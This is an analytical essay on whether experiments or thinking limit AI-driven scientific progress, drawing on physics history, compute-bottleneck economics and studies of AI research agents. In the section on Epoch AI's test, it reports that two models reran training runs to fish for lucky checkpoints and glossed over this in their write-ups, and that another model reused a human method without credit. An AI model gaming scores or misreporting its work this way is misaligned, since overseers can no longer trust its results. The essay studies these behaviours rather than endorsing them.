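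The 48-year wait to detect the Higgs boson hardly delayed the rest of the theory. Physicists used the Higgs field to predict the masses of two other particles, the W and the Z, and found both in 1983. They also worked out that the new collider was bound to reveal something new. Without a Higgs boson or something else with the same effect, their equations gave impossible probabilities, greater than 1, for certain collisions at energies the collider could reach. But they couldn't deduce what the collider would find. The theory didn't specify the Higgs boson's mass, and Stephen Hawking bet 100 dollars that nobody would find the particle.

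Many of the same physicists also expected the collider to find supersymmetric particles. Supersymmetry, which theorists developed in the 1970s, gives every known kind of particle a partner. It would solve a problem with the Higgs boson, which quantum effects ought to make enormously heavier than it is, unless those effects cancel out with extraordinary precision. The partners would produce the cancellation if they weren't too heavy. The collider has found none of them. They might be too heavy for it to produce, but the heavier they are, the less well they solve the problem that made physicists expect them.

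Physicists were rightly more confident about the Higgs boson than about supersymmetry, so argument did help them rank the two ideas. But it didn't enable them to predict that supersymmetry would fail to show up. While they waited for experiments, theorists spent decades working out the details of particles that may not exist. A faster thinker with the same data could have written the same papers much sooner, but still wouldn't have known whether they were right.

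### Reading the genome

Yudkowsky and Soares cite the Human Genome Project as an example of people removing a bottleneck by working on it. Its planners expected it to take fifteen years and cost $3 billion. It finished two years early and $300 million under budget, after better methods and equipment let researchers do most of the work in the last two years. Some of the gain came from computing. Celera, a company racing the public project, broke DNA into millions of random fragments, read them, and used computers to fit them together by their overlaps, which avoided much of the slow mapping in the laboratory.

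No amount of thinking could have replaced sequencing the human genome. The laws of gravity are short, so a modest number of observations can distinguish them from rival theories. But the genome has about three billion letters, and many of them are accidents of our ancestors' history that no theory implies. Many biologists guessed that people have between 50,000 and 100,000 genes, but the sequence showed that the number is nearer 20,000. Waiting for the sequence also delayed other research. Geneticists traced Huntington's disease to a region of chromosome 4 in 1983, then took ten years to find the gene. A finished sequence would have shortened that search.

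Saving two years out of fifteen is a modest gain, and the Human Genome Project left about 8 per cent of the genome unread until 2022. Later progress supports Yudkowsky and Soares better. A laboratory can now read a person's genome in about a day, because researchers invented quite different ways of reading DNA. These methods took many years of laboratory work to develop, but they made each later reading far quicker.

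### Three frames of a falling apple

Yudkowsky's bolder claim about the falling apple comes from *That Alien Message*, a story he published in 2008. In a world where the average IQ is 140, stars begin to brighten and dim, one per second, in a pattern aimed at the Earth. People receive about four million bits over a month and a half, then nothing for ten years. They work out that the bits form a picture of a five-dimensional space. Later pictures show objects moving, and people use them to infer the laws of physics there. They turn out to be living in a simulation run by much slower and less intelligent beings.

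Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used his observations very inefficiently. By the third frame from a webcam, he writes, general relativity would be "a hypothesis under direct consideration", though perhaps less favoured than Newton's theory. He says the only theoretical limit is that one binary digit can't be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability, so *n* digits can at best single out one possibility in 2ⁿ. An uncompressed webcam frame of 640 by 480 pixels, at 24 binary digits per pixel, has about 7.4 million digits, far more than it takes to write down Einstein's equations.

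The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, examined in 2023 whether these digits contain the information needed. A few frames might show that objects exist in three dimensions and that the apple accelerates. But later frames mostly repeat the earlier ones, and higher resolution doesn't help if the images lack the relevant information. A video of two apples falling side by side would even seem to contradict Newton's law of gravity, since they don't visibly approach each other. If they weigh 100 grams each and are half a metre apart, their gravity moves each of them about a millionth of a millimetre in ten seconds, while a gentle breeze pushes billions of times harder. To measure such a force, Henry Cavendish had to build a balance with a 160-kilogram ball and shield it from draughts.

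Newton's and Einstein's predictions for a falling apple differ by roughly one part in a billion, too small a difference for any webcam to detect. titotal also reveals that the essay's pictures of an apple and of grass came from computer graphics programs that contained neither theory.

As titotal admits, Yudkowsky may have meant only that the superintelligence would think of general relativity. Yudkowsky may well be right about that, since mathematicians invented curved geometries before physicists had any use for them. But thinking of a theory doesn't replace the experiment that tests it. The frames fit both Newton's theory and general relativity, just as the Austrian swans fitted both of Masrani's laws, so the superintelligence would still need an observation such as Mercury's orbit to choose between them. In Yudkowsky's own story, the characters have two leading theories after the first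 picture and can't choose between them for ten years, until the first 128 digits of the second picture settle the matter.

A real AI could still start with every measurement scientists have published, so it would not necessarily be short of data. titotal thinks an AI given the information physicists had could have found their laws much faster.

### Why simulation can't always take over

A machine that already knew the relevant laws might hope to replace experiments with simulations. The physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram, in *Can AI Solve Science?*, argues that no intelligence could do this in every case. His standard examples are cellular automata, in which simple rules determine the colours of a row of cells from the colours of the row before. Under the one called rule 30, a cell's next colour depends on its present colour and those of its two neighbours:

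next = left XOR (centre OR right)

Here black counts as true and white as false, and XOR means that exactly one of the two sides is true. From a single black cell, the rule produces a pattern that looks largely random. Wolfram believes that there is generally no way to find a distant row without computing every row before it, which he calls computational irreducibility. He argues that natural systems also perform computations, usually as sophisticated as any that we or an AI could use to predict them, so we can't expect to predict their results without computing each step. This principle is unproven, and in 2019 he was still offering a prize for a proof that rule 30 has no substantial shortcut.

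Wolfram also trained a neural network on 32 million examples of another cellular automaton. It predicted the simple parts of the pattern well and the complicated parts only roughly. He still thinks some prediction is possible, because irreducible systems always contain what he calls pockets of reducibility, aspects that people can predict with little computation. For example, astronomers can predict an eclipse centuries ahead without tracking every rock on the moon.

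If Wolfram is right, a thinker who knew every law of nature would still sometimes find it quickest to run the experiment. But his argument limits only how many steps a calculation can skip, not how long each step takes. Forecasters can compute ten days of weather in a few hours. Simulating molecules, however, is much slower than the real process. Even a supercomputer built for the purpose needs about a day to simulate a ten-thousandth of a second of a protein's motion. The AI system AlphaFold avoids this by predicting a protein's final shape without simulating how it folds, and nobody knows how many other such shortcuts exist.

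The FAQ answer *Wouldn't a superintelligence be slowed down* suggests that a fast theorist could survey many possible technologies and choose the one that needs the fewest experiments. Engineers already prefer parts whose behaviour they can calculate. Such a choice helps less in medicine, where researchers have to deal with the human body as it is.

### What famous cases can't tell us

Walker's use of the 1795 observations shows that new knowledge doesn't always require new data, and Vulcan shows that careful reasoning from a successful theory isn't always enough. But we can't judge from famous cases how often either happens, because people remember the predictions that came true. The famous cases also come largely from physics and astronomy, where the laws are short and precise records go back centuries.

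People can cite the Higgs boson to argue that experiments are the bottleneck in science, or the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 to argue that ideas are, so the conclusion can depend on the case chosen. As Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* recounts, the physicist Hendrik Lorentz reconciled the Michelson–Morley result with the ether by supposing that objects shrink as they move through it. Einstein offered a better explanation in 1905, 18 years after the experiment.

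*The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more systematic approach, in which a committee of experts would secretly choose a past breakthrough, give an AI only what people knew beforehand, and see whether it made the discovery. This would prevent developers from choosing a convenient case. But the committee would still be choosing among successes, so an AI that always explained an odd orbit by proposing a new planet would pass when tested on Uranus, without being tested on Mercury, where that explanation was wrong.

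Early attempts to reproduce later discoveries with AI trained on old text have mostly failed. The Chinese newspaper article *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026) describes a model that Michael Hla trained only on text from before 1900. When given the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, the model once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to Einstein's 1905 explanation. More often it imitated the language of old physics books. Another team's model, meant to have no information from after 1930, sometimes answered questions about the 1950s correctly. The team had found that dates in historical archives are not always accurate.

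Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, expects such failures. He argues that Einstein had too little data to generalise from and made a conceptual leap that language models are structurally unable to make. Yudkowsky and Soares cite the same scarcity of data as evidence that a good thinker can do a lot with little. Hla's model is too small to show which view is right. One version, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, has 3.29 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and was originally trained on 22 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), a small fraction of what leading models learn from, according to its page. A larger model would be a better test, but there may not be enough surviving text from before 1900 to train one.

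## Calculations of how much slow experiments hold back fast thinkers

Famous cases can't tell us how often thinking will replace an experiment, but we can work out how much it would matter. The simplest calculation comes from computing. In 1967 the American computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that extra processors speed up only the part of a program that they can share between them. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies Amdahl's law to science. If a fraction *f* of the work goes *S* times faster and the rest takes as long as before, then:

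overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*S*)

The shopping trip in Yudkowsky and Soares's *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* lasts three hours, two of which are spent riding a horse to the shop and back. A car ten times faster than the horse would cut the travel to 12 minutes and the whole trip to an hour and 12 minutes, which is 2.5 times faster. No vehicle could make the trip more than three times faster, because the hour in the shop would remain.

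Suppose a research project takes ten years, four of thinking and six of waiting for experiments. A mind that thought a million times faster would finish the thinking in about two minutes, but the project would still take six years, so it would go only 1.7 times faster. If the same mind also found a way to halve the time spent on experiments, the project would take three years and go 3.3 times faster. If it cut the experiments to six months, the project would go 20 times faster.

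Once thinking takes almost no time, the speed-up depends on how much of the six years of experiments better thinking can remove. Amdahl's formula can't tell us this, because it requires the answer as an input. Duraisamy calls the analysis simplistic for the same reason. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the answer to be "a lot". They imagine a civilisation of brilliant scientists and engineers running at 10,000 times our speed, who would notice that they were mostly waiting for results and would work on shortening the wait. Six years would feel like 60,000 to them, which is plenty of time to look for a quicker method, if there is one.

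### Finding one hypothesis among 1,024

A puzzle shows how much the design of experiments can matter. Suppose researchers have 1,024 rival hypotheses and know that exactly one is true. Each test takes a month and gives a yes-or-no result.

They could test the hypotheses one at a time. In the worst case, they would get 1,023 negative results over 85 years and infer that the last hypothesis was true. Alternatively, they could design a test for which half of the hypotheses predict a yes and half predict a no, discard the half that the result rules out, and repeat the process with the rest. Since 1,024 is 2¹⁰, they would need only ten tests, which would take ten months.

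They could even finish in one month. They would number the hypotheses from 0 to 1,023 in binary, giving each a ten-digit label, and design one test for each digit. The hypotheses with a 1 in that place would predict a yes, and the others a no. No test depends on the result of another, so all ten could run at once, and the answers would give the label of the true hypothesis.

The researchers still need ten results, because nine yes-or-no answers have only 512 possible combinations, too few to tell 1,024 hypotheses apart. To need fewer results, they would first have to rule out some hypotheses by argument. If that left only 16, four results would be enough.

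Whether suitable tests exist depends on the subject. If one of 1,024 blood samples contains a virus, a laboratory can mix drops from half of them and test the mixture to learn which half contains it. Physicists comparing theories of dark matter have to find an experiment for which the theories predict different results, and it may split the list very unevenly.

Real tests are also sometimes wrong. If each gives the wrong answer one time in ten, the chance that all ten are right is only 35 per cent. Running every test seven times and taking the majority answer raises the chance to 97 per cent but requires 70 results. A cleverer scheme could need fewer, though according to information theory a reliable answer needs at least about 19. If the tests were wrong four times in ten, the minimum would be about 340. Repeats can run side by side, so noise may increase the number of tests more than the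 waiting time. But repeats help only if their errors are independent. The physicists in Italy timed thousands of neutrinos, and the badly attached cable affected every measurement.

The puzzle also assumes that the true hypothesis is on the list. If it isn't, the ten answers will still give the label of a false hypothesis. Testing that hypothesis by itself might expose the mistake but, as with Vulcan, wouldn't supply the missing idea. On Deutsch's view, somebody has to conjecture it.

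The economists Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery*, model what happens when AI decides the order of tests. They treat coming up with hypotheses as making predictions about a vast number of possible combinations. Scientists have traditionally used theory or intuition to decide which combinations to test, but they increasingly use AI instead. Suppose one of 1,000 candidate molecules would make a good drug. Chemists who tested them in random order would need about 500 tests on average, but if an AI ranked the right molecule among its top 20, they would need at most 20.

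In this model, better thinking reduces the number of tests but not the time each test takes. The model fits the search for a molecule better than the search for an explanation, because chemists can list the possible molecules in advance.

### Amodei's forecast for biology

The best-known forecast for a whole laboratory science comes from Dario Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works at 10 to 100 times human speed. He then asks what else would hold it back, much as an air force that is short of planes gains nothing by hiring more pilots. His list has five items:

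- the speed of the outside world, including cells and animals that develop at their own pace;
- missing data, as in particle physics;
- systems too complex or chaotic for anyone to predict;
- laws, habits and the need to avoid harming people;
- the laws of physics.

Amodei accepts that many experiments must be run in sequence, so a cancer cure may take some minimum time however intelligent the researchers are. He still expects powerful AI to speed up biology at least tenfold, so that 50 to 100 years of progress would take five to ten years.

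He argues that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, accounts for more than half of the progress in biology. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that the discoveries depend more on skill than on long searches. Most of them don't depend on one another, so an AI could pursue many at once. Many could also have come sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes.

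CRISPR is a weaker example than it looks, because biologists worked out what it was for by noticing that it contained pieces of viral DNA, and they couldn't notice that until other researchers had sequenced enough viruses. They then did more experiments to find out how it cuts DNA. A cleverer biologist would surely have made these discoveries sooner, but not necessarily 25 years sooner.

Amodei is very sceptical that AI could deliver 100 years of progress in one year, yet he is open to 1,000 years of progress in five to ten. These rates are about the same, so the two views are consistent only if experiments delay progress instead of limiting its speed. In the puzzle, ten tests run side by side took a month, and with enough laboratories ten thousand would take no longer. But ten tests that each depended on the last would take ten months, however many laboratories there were. For Amodei, then,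 the delay depends on the longest chain of experiments, and he guesses that "a few tries" will usually be enough.

Amodei has no measurements of such chains, and a tenfold speed-up is possible only if they take little time. By Amdahl's formula, a ten-year project with six years of experiments could finish in one year only if the experiments took less than a year. He expects shorter clinical trials to save some of that time. He says trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect a small benefit. Other delays would remain. He thinks AI might double the human lifespan within the decade, but adds in a footnote that we might not know it by then.

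Amodei wants economists to study what he calls the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much being smarter helps with a given task. Benjamin Jones (2025) builds a model to quantify this in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*. The result depends on what share of research tasks AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how strongly the remaining tasks act as bottlenecks. People disagree about how strong those bottlenecks are in cancer research, so anyone applying the model there would first have to measure them.

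### When the experiment is a computation

Most attempts to measure how much experiments slow progress focus on AI research, because an intelligence explosion would begin there. AI researchers usually test an idea by training a model with it and seeing whether the model improves, so their experiments need computing power, or "compute", rather than cells or telescopes. If a company automated its researchers, it would suddenly be able to do far more thinking but would still have the same number of chips.

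Economists would ask whether thinking and compute are complements or substitutes. Bicycle frames and wheels are complements, since a factory that runs out of wheels gains nothing from more frames, while gas and electric heating are substitutes. The usual measure is the elasticity of substitution, σ. If compute becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to researchers' wages and companies respond by using 2 per cent more of it per researcher, σ is 2. Enough thinking can make up for a shortage of compute if σ is above 1, but if σ is below 1, the shortage puts an upper limit on progress, however much thinking is added.

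Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by the researcher Tom Davidson, uses a standard formula to find the ceiling:

*Y* = [*α* *K*^ρ + (1 − *α*) *L*^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here *Y* is the speed of progress in AI software, *K* is compute, *L* is thinking, and *α* is the weight of compute, which Davidson sets at one half. The parameter ρ equals 1 − 1/σ, so it is negative for complements. With today's values of *K*, *L* and *Y* all set to 1 and compute held fixed, the formula gives these speeds:

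| ρ | σ | Ten times the thinking | A thousand times the thinking | Unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 6 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no ceiling |

Researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, pointed out that σ is about 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. If the same held for AI research, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make progress only six times faster. Using estimates from other parts of the economy, the maximum speedup ranges from about 2 to 100 times.

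Davidson gives several reasons to distrust these figures. Economists typically measure ρ where the ratio of labour to capital varies by about a factor of two, while an explosion would multiply the thinking by thousands. By the formula, doubling the thinking speeds progress up by 1.33 times if ρ is −1, where the ceiling is 2, and by 1.41 times if ρ is 0, where there is no ceiling, so data from that range can hardly distinguish the two cases. The economic estimates also cover the effect of more workers, not smarter ones. When forecasters asked eight AI researchers what would happen if everyone in the field were as good as its best people, their median guess was that progress would be six times faster.

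Davidson also finds the low ceilings hard to believe. With unlimited talent, he says, a company could run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones early and improve every stage of the process. He therefore puts ρ between −0.2 and 0. This range reflects his judgement of how much thinking can save on experiments, so it isn't independent evidence on that question. He gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that software alone could bring an improvement equivalent to 100,000 times more training compute in under a year.

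The result is also sensitive to *α*. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimate that compute accounts for about two-thirds of research spending at leading AI companies. Setting *α* to two-thirds instead of one half lowers the ceiling for a ρ of −0.2 from 32 to less than 8.

### One set of data, two opposite answers

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) contains the first estimate based on data about AI companies. Whitfill and Wu collected figures on staff, wages, compute and compute prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, for a total of 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They then looked at how compute per employee changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages.

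When Whitfill and Wu counted raw compute, they estimated σ at 2.58, so thinking and compute were strong substitutes. But researchers may need experiments close in size to the largest models, and those models kept growing. When they instead counted how many such experiments a company could run, they estimated σ at −0.10. Negative values are impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would make thinking and experiments perfect complements.

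The answers differ because the price of compute fell while the price of a large experiment rose. Throughout, companies spent a growing share of their money on compute. Based on the falling price of compute, this suggests that companies were choosing compute over staff and that the two are substitutes. But if the relevant price is that of a large experiment, companies spent more as the price rose, apparently because they couldn't do without the experiments, which suggests that compute and staff are complements.

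Neither figure is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no data on research compute for most companies and years, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. As a result, the number of large experiments never varies in their data. Calculating the price of compute differently also lowers the estimate of 2.58 to 0.89. They describe the results of such checks as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 implies complements rather than substitutes.

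The disagreement is over whether small experiments are enough. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so an AI company could run more experiments on the same chips. Whitfill and Wu reply that better algorithms also make the largest models more powerful for the same compute, so an experiment at that scale still uses the same share of the company's chips. Davidson answers in the Forethought note that the number of experiments the world can run near the largest scale has fallen over the past ten years, while algorithms have kept improving. This is good evidence that such experiments aren't a strict limit on progress, but it doesn't rule out a milder one, because the number of researchers grew enormously over the same period and may have made up for the decline in experiments.

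### Estimates from 2026

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) tries to measure the feedback loop as a whole. It estimates how much more productive AI research becomes with each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI. The paper calculates that progress would keep accelerating without more people or chips if each point raised research productivity by at least 15 per cent. It puts the actual figure since early 2025 at about 9 per cent at most. This estimate is based on a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said that its Claude models made them four times more productive, during a period when the models gained 16 points.

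That 9 per cent is an average, and Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing. If the whole gain had come with the last eight points, it would be 19 per cent a point, which is above the threshold. But they also think the engineers probably overestimated their gains, and research depends on more than engineers. If compute contributes two-thirds, as Ho and Whitfill estimate, making people four times more productive would speed up research only about 1.6 times, or 3 per cent a point. This approach doesn't require knowing σ, because a direct measurement of research productivity would already include the time lost to a shortage of experiments. But nobody has made that measurement yet, and the effect could shrink as compute runs short.

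Chan, Winter and colleagues, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, are more inclined to expect an explosion in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026). They rely on Ho and Whitfill's estimates of the returns to research, which equal 1 if doubling the research effort doubles the efficiency of AI software. Fully automated research would speed itself up if the returns were above 1 and fade if they were below. The central estimates for three areas of AI are between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues calculate that progress would be ten times faster within about a year and a half if the returns stayed that high and no other bottleneck appeared.

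Ho and Whitfill warn that these estimates count only people as research effort. When they include compute, with ρ set to 0, they have to divide the estimates by three, which puts all of them below 1. The same data can therefore imply an explosion or a fizzle, depending on whether experiments can keep up with the researchers.

The time it takes to train models is also a problem. In Chan and colleagues' calculation, software efficiency first doubles in 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the one before. The third takes less than three months and the ninth about two weeks. But training a leading model can take three months or more, so the later doublings would have to come from improving existing models or from much shorter training runs. Chan and colleagues mention both possibilities and say there is no direct evidence on how far either can go.

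Other models make different assumptions about experiments. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) holds the compute for experiments constant while the amount of thinking grows with the quality of the software. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) covers only AI replacing human thinking, and states that it can't show when a shortage of compute for experiments would prevent an explosion. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, by the economist Philip Trammell, adds a limit on how much research people or machines can do at the same time. The usual models leave out this limit, so they don't distinguish between ten tests in a month and ten tests in ten months.

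More statistics on past spending are unlikely to settle which assumption is right. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen amounts of compute and seeing how much they discover. Cunningham and colleagues propose that companies also vary the number of researchers. They admit this would be expensive, and suggest companies could save money by using AI systems in place of human researchers.

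## Controlled studies of AI systems doing research

Nobody has yet run the experiment Ho and Whitfill proposed, which would assign compute at random. But several teams have given AI systems a research problem and a budget for experiments, then read the logs to find out where the work went wrong. If experiments were the bottleneck, the systems should have used up their budgets while they still had promising ideas to test.

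### A training method the models had never seen

Epoch AI tested whether two models could invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had just published. The researchers' method, from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), changes how a language model learns from its own attempts at programming or mathematics. Usually the model gets one number per attempt, such as 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, which doesn't show where the attempt went wrong. But a failed program often produces an error message. The new method shows the model this message, lets it reconsider the attempt, and trains it to answer more like the version of itself that had read the message.

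Owen and Bye (2026) report in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* how OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did without having seen this paper. Each had a strong older method to improve on and 3,000 hours of graphics processor (GPU) time, but no internet access. Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, and Fable 5's method brought no improvement. More generous scoring would give Sol 35 per cent, but its method made training much slower, and the part that helped seems to have come from earlier work.

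Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs, which made a good score by chance more likely. Fable 5 wrote in its working notes that it was doing this "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved copies of the model it was training that happened to score well. Its final write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them at all. Both models lacked a good conjecture and used some of their experiments to hide this, so more GPU time would probably have led to more reruns.

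Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, came out before Epoch finished its write-up and had apparently memorised the human paper. Astra got the best score of all the models by partly rebuilding the human method, without crediting it. Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild the method but stopped after several bad results. Epoch also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these models matched the original score, so Owen and Bye conclude that both having ideas and carrying them out are bottlenecks.

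Fable 5.1 came up with a method that works but rejected it because of a failed experiment. The fault probably lay in the model's own code or settings. The physicists who timed the neutrinos faced the same Duhem–Quine problem, but they kept looking for an error until they found the bad cable.

The comparison is hard for the models because Epoch chose a case where humans had succeeded. Most human researchers with the same starting point and the same 3,000 hours would probably not have thought of this method either.

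### Two questions from unpublished papers

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) set a more open task than Epoch's, which gave models a specific score to raise. The study used the central questions of two papers that other researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data no longer resemble the data a model was built for. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 to cover the cost of running the model itself, and separate credits for GPUs. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed what it wrote.

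The agent handled the engineering without help, although nine of eleven collaborators surveyed beforehand expected it to get stuck in errors it couldn't fix. It repaired crashing GPU machines and ran hundreds of experiments. But the reviewers rejected both papers, giving one a score of 2 out of 6 and the other a 1.

Both reviewers found the agent's first guesses reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. The agent tested these guesses on small datasets, many of them artificial or hand-picked, and dropped each one when the results were weak. In the study of changing data, it went through six approaches in fourteen hours. With 110 hours left, it decided to argue that no detector of the kind it wanted could exist. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. In Deutsch's terms, the agent had found its guesses problematic but treated them as refuted.

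The agent could also send drafts for criticism to a copy of itself that acted as a referee. The referee never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made, but mixed them with minor ones. The agent responded by adding caveats and narrowing its claims. It hardly ever went back to think of a different approach, which Popper's cycle requires after a failed test.

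Kirgis and colleagues don't think a lack of experiments explains the failures. The reviewers objected to the choice of experiments rather than their number. Neither run used all its computing resources, and both spent less than half of the money allotted for thinking. The human authors, however, had worked for months and used far more GPU time. Larger experiments would have helped, but the agent didn't run them even though it could have.

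A repeat of the second study with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in a different way. Sol spent most of its $3,000 budget trying out hypotheses and had little left by the time it began to scale one up. It ran out of money for thinking after just over two days, with nearly 100 hours still left to wait for results.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the work. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. The team includes Arvind Narayanan, who argued with Cotra about AI's speed limits. The team released the reviews, and the logs for the question whose original paper is now public, so others can check their interpretation. The instructions may also have contributed to the result, because they required a paper and gave the agent no way to report that it had nothing worth publishing.

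### Ideas that looked better before anyone tried them

Deutsch expects argument to eliminate most bad ideas. Chenglei Si, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Diyi Yang, at Stanford, have collected evidence on how well experts can judge ideas for AI research before anyone tries them. In their first study, in 2024, specialists in natural language processing rated written proposals without knowing whether a person or a language model had produced them. The model's proposals scored about 5.6 out of 10 for novelty, and the human proposals scored about 4.8.

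*The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025) recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each of them one of these proposals. Each researcher spent more than 100 hours carrying it out and wrote a four-page paper. When other experts reviewed the papers, scores for novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality had fallen significantly more for the model's ideas than for the human ideas. The human ideas now scored higher on many measures.

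The papers based on human ideas also scored low, averaging 4.0 overall and 4.8 for effectiveness, where 5 means mixed results with very small gains. So the study compares two rather weak sets of ideas, and the AI set came from a 2024 model.

The expert reviewers overrated the model's ideas even after reading each proposal, which is some evidence against the view that a fast thinker could do most of its criticism without experiments. But proposals for new ways of prompting a language model often include little explanation of why they should work, so critics have less to attack than they would in an explanation of the seasons. Experts may do better where there is more theory to argue from.

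### Predicting orbits without finding gravity

A different kind of study tests whether a model that predicts well has found the explanation behind its predictions. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, simulated ten million solar systems using Newton's laws and trained a model to predict where each planet would be next. On solar systems it had never seen, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in the planets' positions.

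They then trained the same model a little further to predict the force on each planet. They gave it the true force at only 1 per cent of the points on the orbits in our solar system, reasoning that a model which already relied on something like Newton's law would need few examples. The model predicted the remaining forces badly.

To find out what the model was doing instead, the researchers gave it more examples and used a program to search for a formula that fit its answers. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none resembled Newton's. In one, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of 2.19 times a mass, and not on distance. When a comparison model received the masses, positions and velocities directly, the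 same program recovered Newton's law every time.

The orbit model is like the spectator in Deutsch's magic-show example, who can predict every trick without knowing how any of them works. More observations of the same kind seem unlikely to have helped, since the model had already trained on 20 billion pieces of data.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, got a similar model to represent Newton's forces by making three changes:

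- They gave it positions as ordinary numbers. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 separate symbols, so their model had to learn from scratch which positions were close together.
- They added random errors to the past positions during training, which taught the model to recover from its own small mistakes.
- They let it see only the last two positions of the planet.

The third change mattered most. A model given the last 100 positions fitted an ellipse to them and extended the curve, much as Johannes Kepler had done before Newton. When the model was given only the last two, it had to calculate the next position from the planet's present motion, and Liu and colleagues could recover the gravitational force almost exactly from its internal activity.

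But the ellipse-fitting model made better predictions, because it was less sensitive to noise. Anyone choosing by accuracy alone would have kept Kepler's approach and thrown away Newton's. Liu and colleagues limited the model to two positions because they already knew that Newton's laws need only two, and they found the force inside it because they knew what to look for. So the key conjecture still came from people. The same is true of an earlier network that recovered the law of gravity from orbital data, since its designers had built Newton's laws of motion into it.

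These experiments show that training a model to predict doesn't automatically give it an explanation. Deutsch makes the stronger claim that present AI cannot create explanations at all. The orbit models were small and were trained only on positions. A large language model can state Newton's law, but only because the law is in its training data. This makes it hard to test whether large models can rediscover something, because the answer has to be kept out of the training data. For example, the team that built the 1930 model found that it had information about the 1950s.

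### Handing the tests to a machine

If AI systems produce far more conjectures than people can check, testing could become the slow step even in fields where each test is quick. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes the validation of AI-generated ideas as the biggest question facing science funders and policymakers. One approach is to automate the checking as well. Kexin Huang, Ying Jin and colleagues built a system to do this in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (2025), and named it POPPER. It works like this:

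1. A language-model agent takes a hypothesis, for example that a certain gene regulates a certain immune signal, and derives a measurable implication from it. People with unusual variants of the gene might have unusual levels of the signal.
2. The system checks that the implication is relevant to the hypothesis, and discards it if not.
3. A second agent finds suitable data, writes the code for a statistical test and runs it. The test gives a *p*-value, which is the probability of a result at least this striking if there were no effect.
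4. The system converts the *p*-value into a score, *e* = 1/(2√*p*), and multiplies it by the scores from earlier tests.
5. If the product reaches a threshold, the system accepts the hypothesis. Otherwise it derives another implication, up to a fixed number of rounds.

For a false-positive rate of at most 10 per cent, the threshold is 10. Suppose the first test gives a *p*-value of 0.04, which converts to a score of 2.5. The second gives 0.64, for a score of 0.625, so the product of the scores falls to about 1.6. The third gives 0.0025, for a score of 10, which raises the product to about 16. This is above the threshold, so the system stops.

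The threshold works because, if there is no effect, each score averages 1, so multiplying the scores is like repeatedly staking all one's money at fair odds. Someone who starts with one dollar has at most a one in ten chance of ever reaching ten dollars, no matter when they stop. Ordinary *p*-values lack this limit, so a researcher who keeps testing until one result looks good will eventually succeed, much as Sol and Fable 5 could improve their scores by rerunning the same method.

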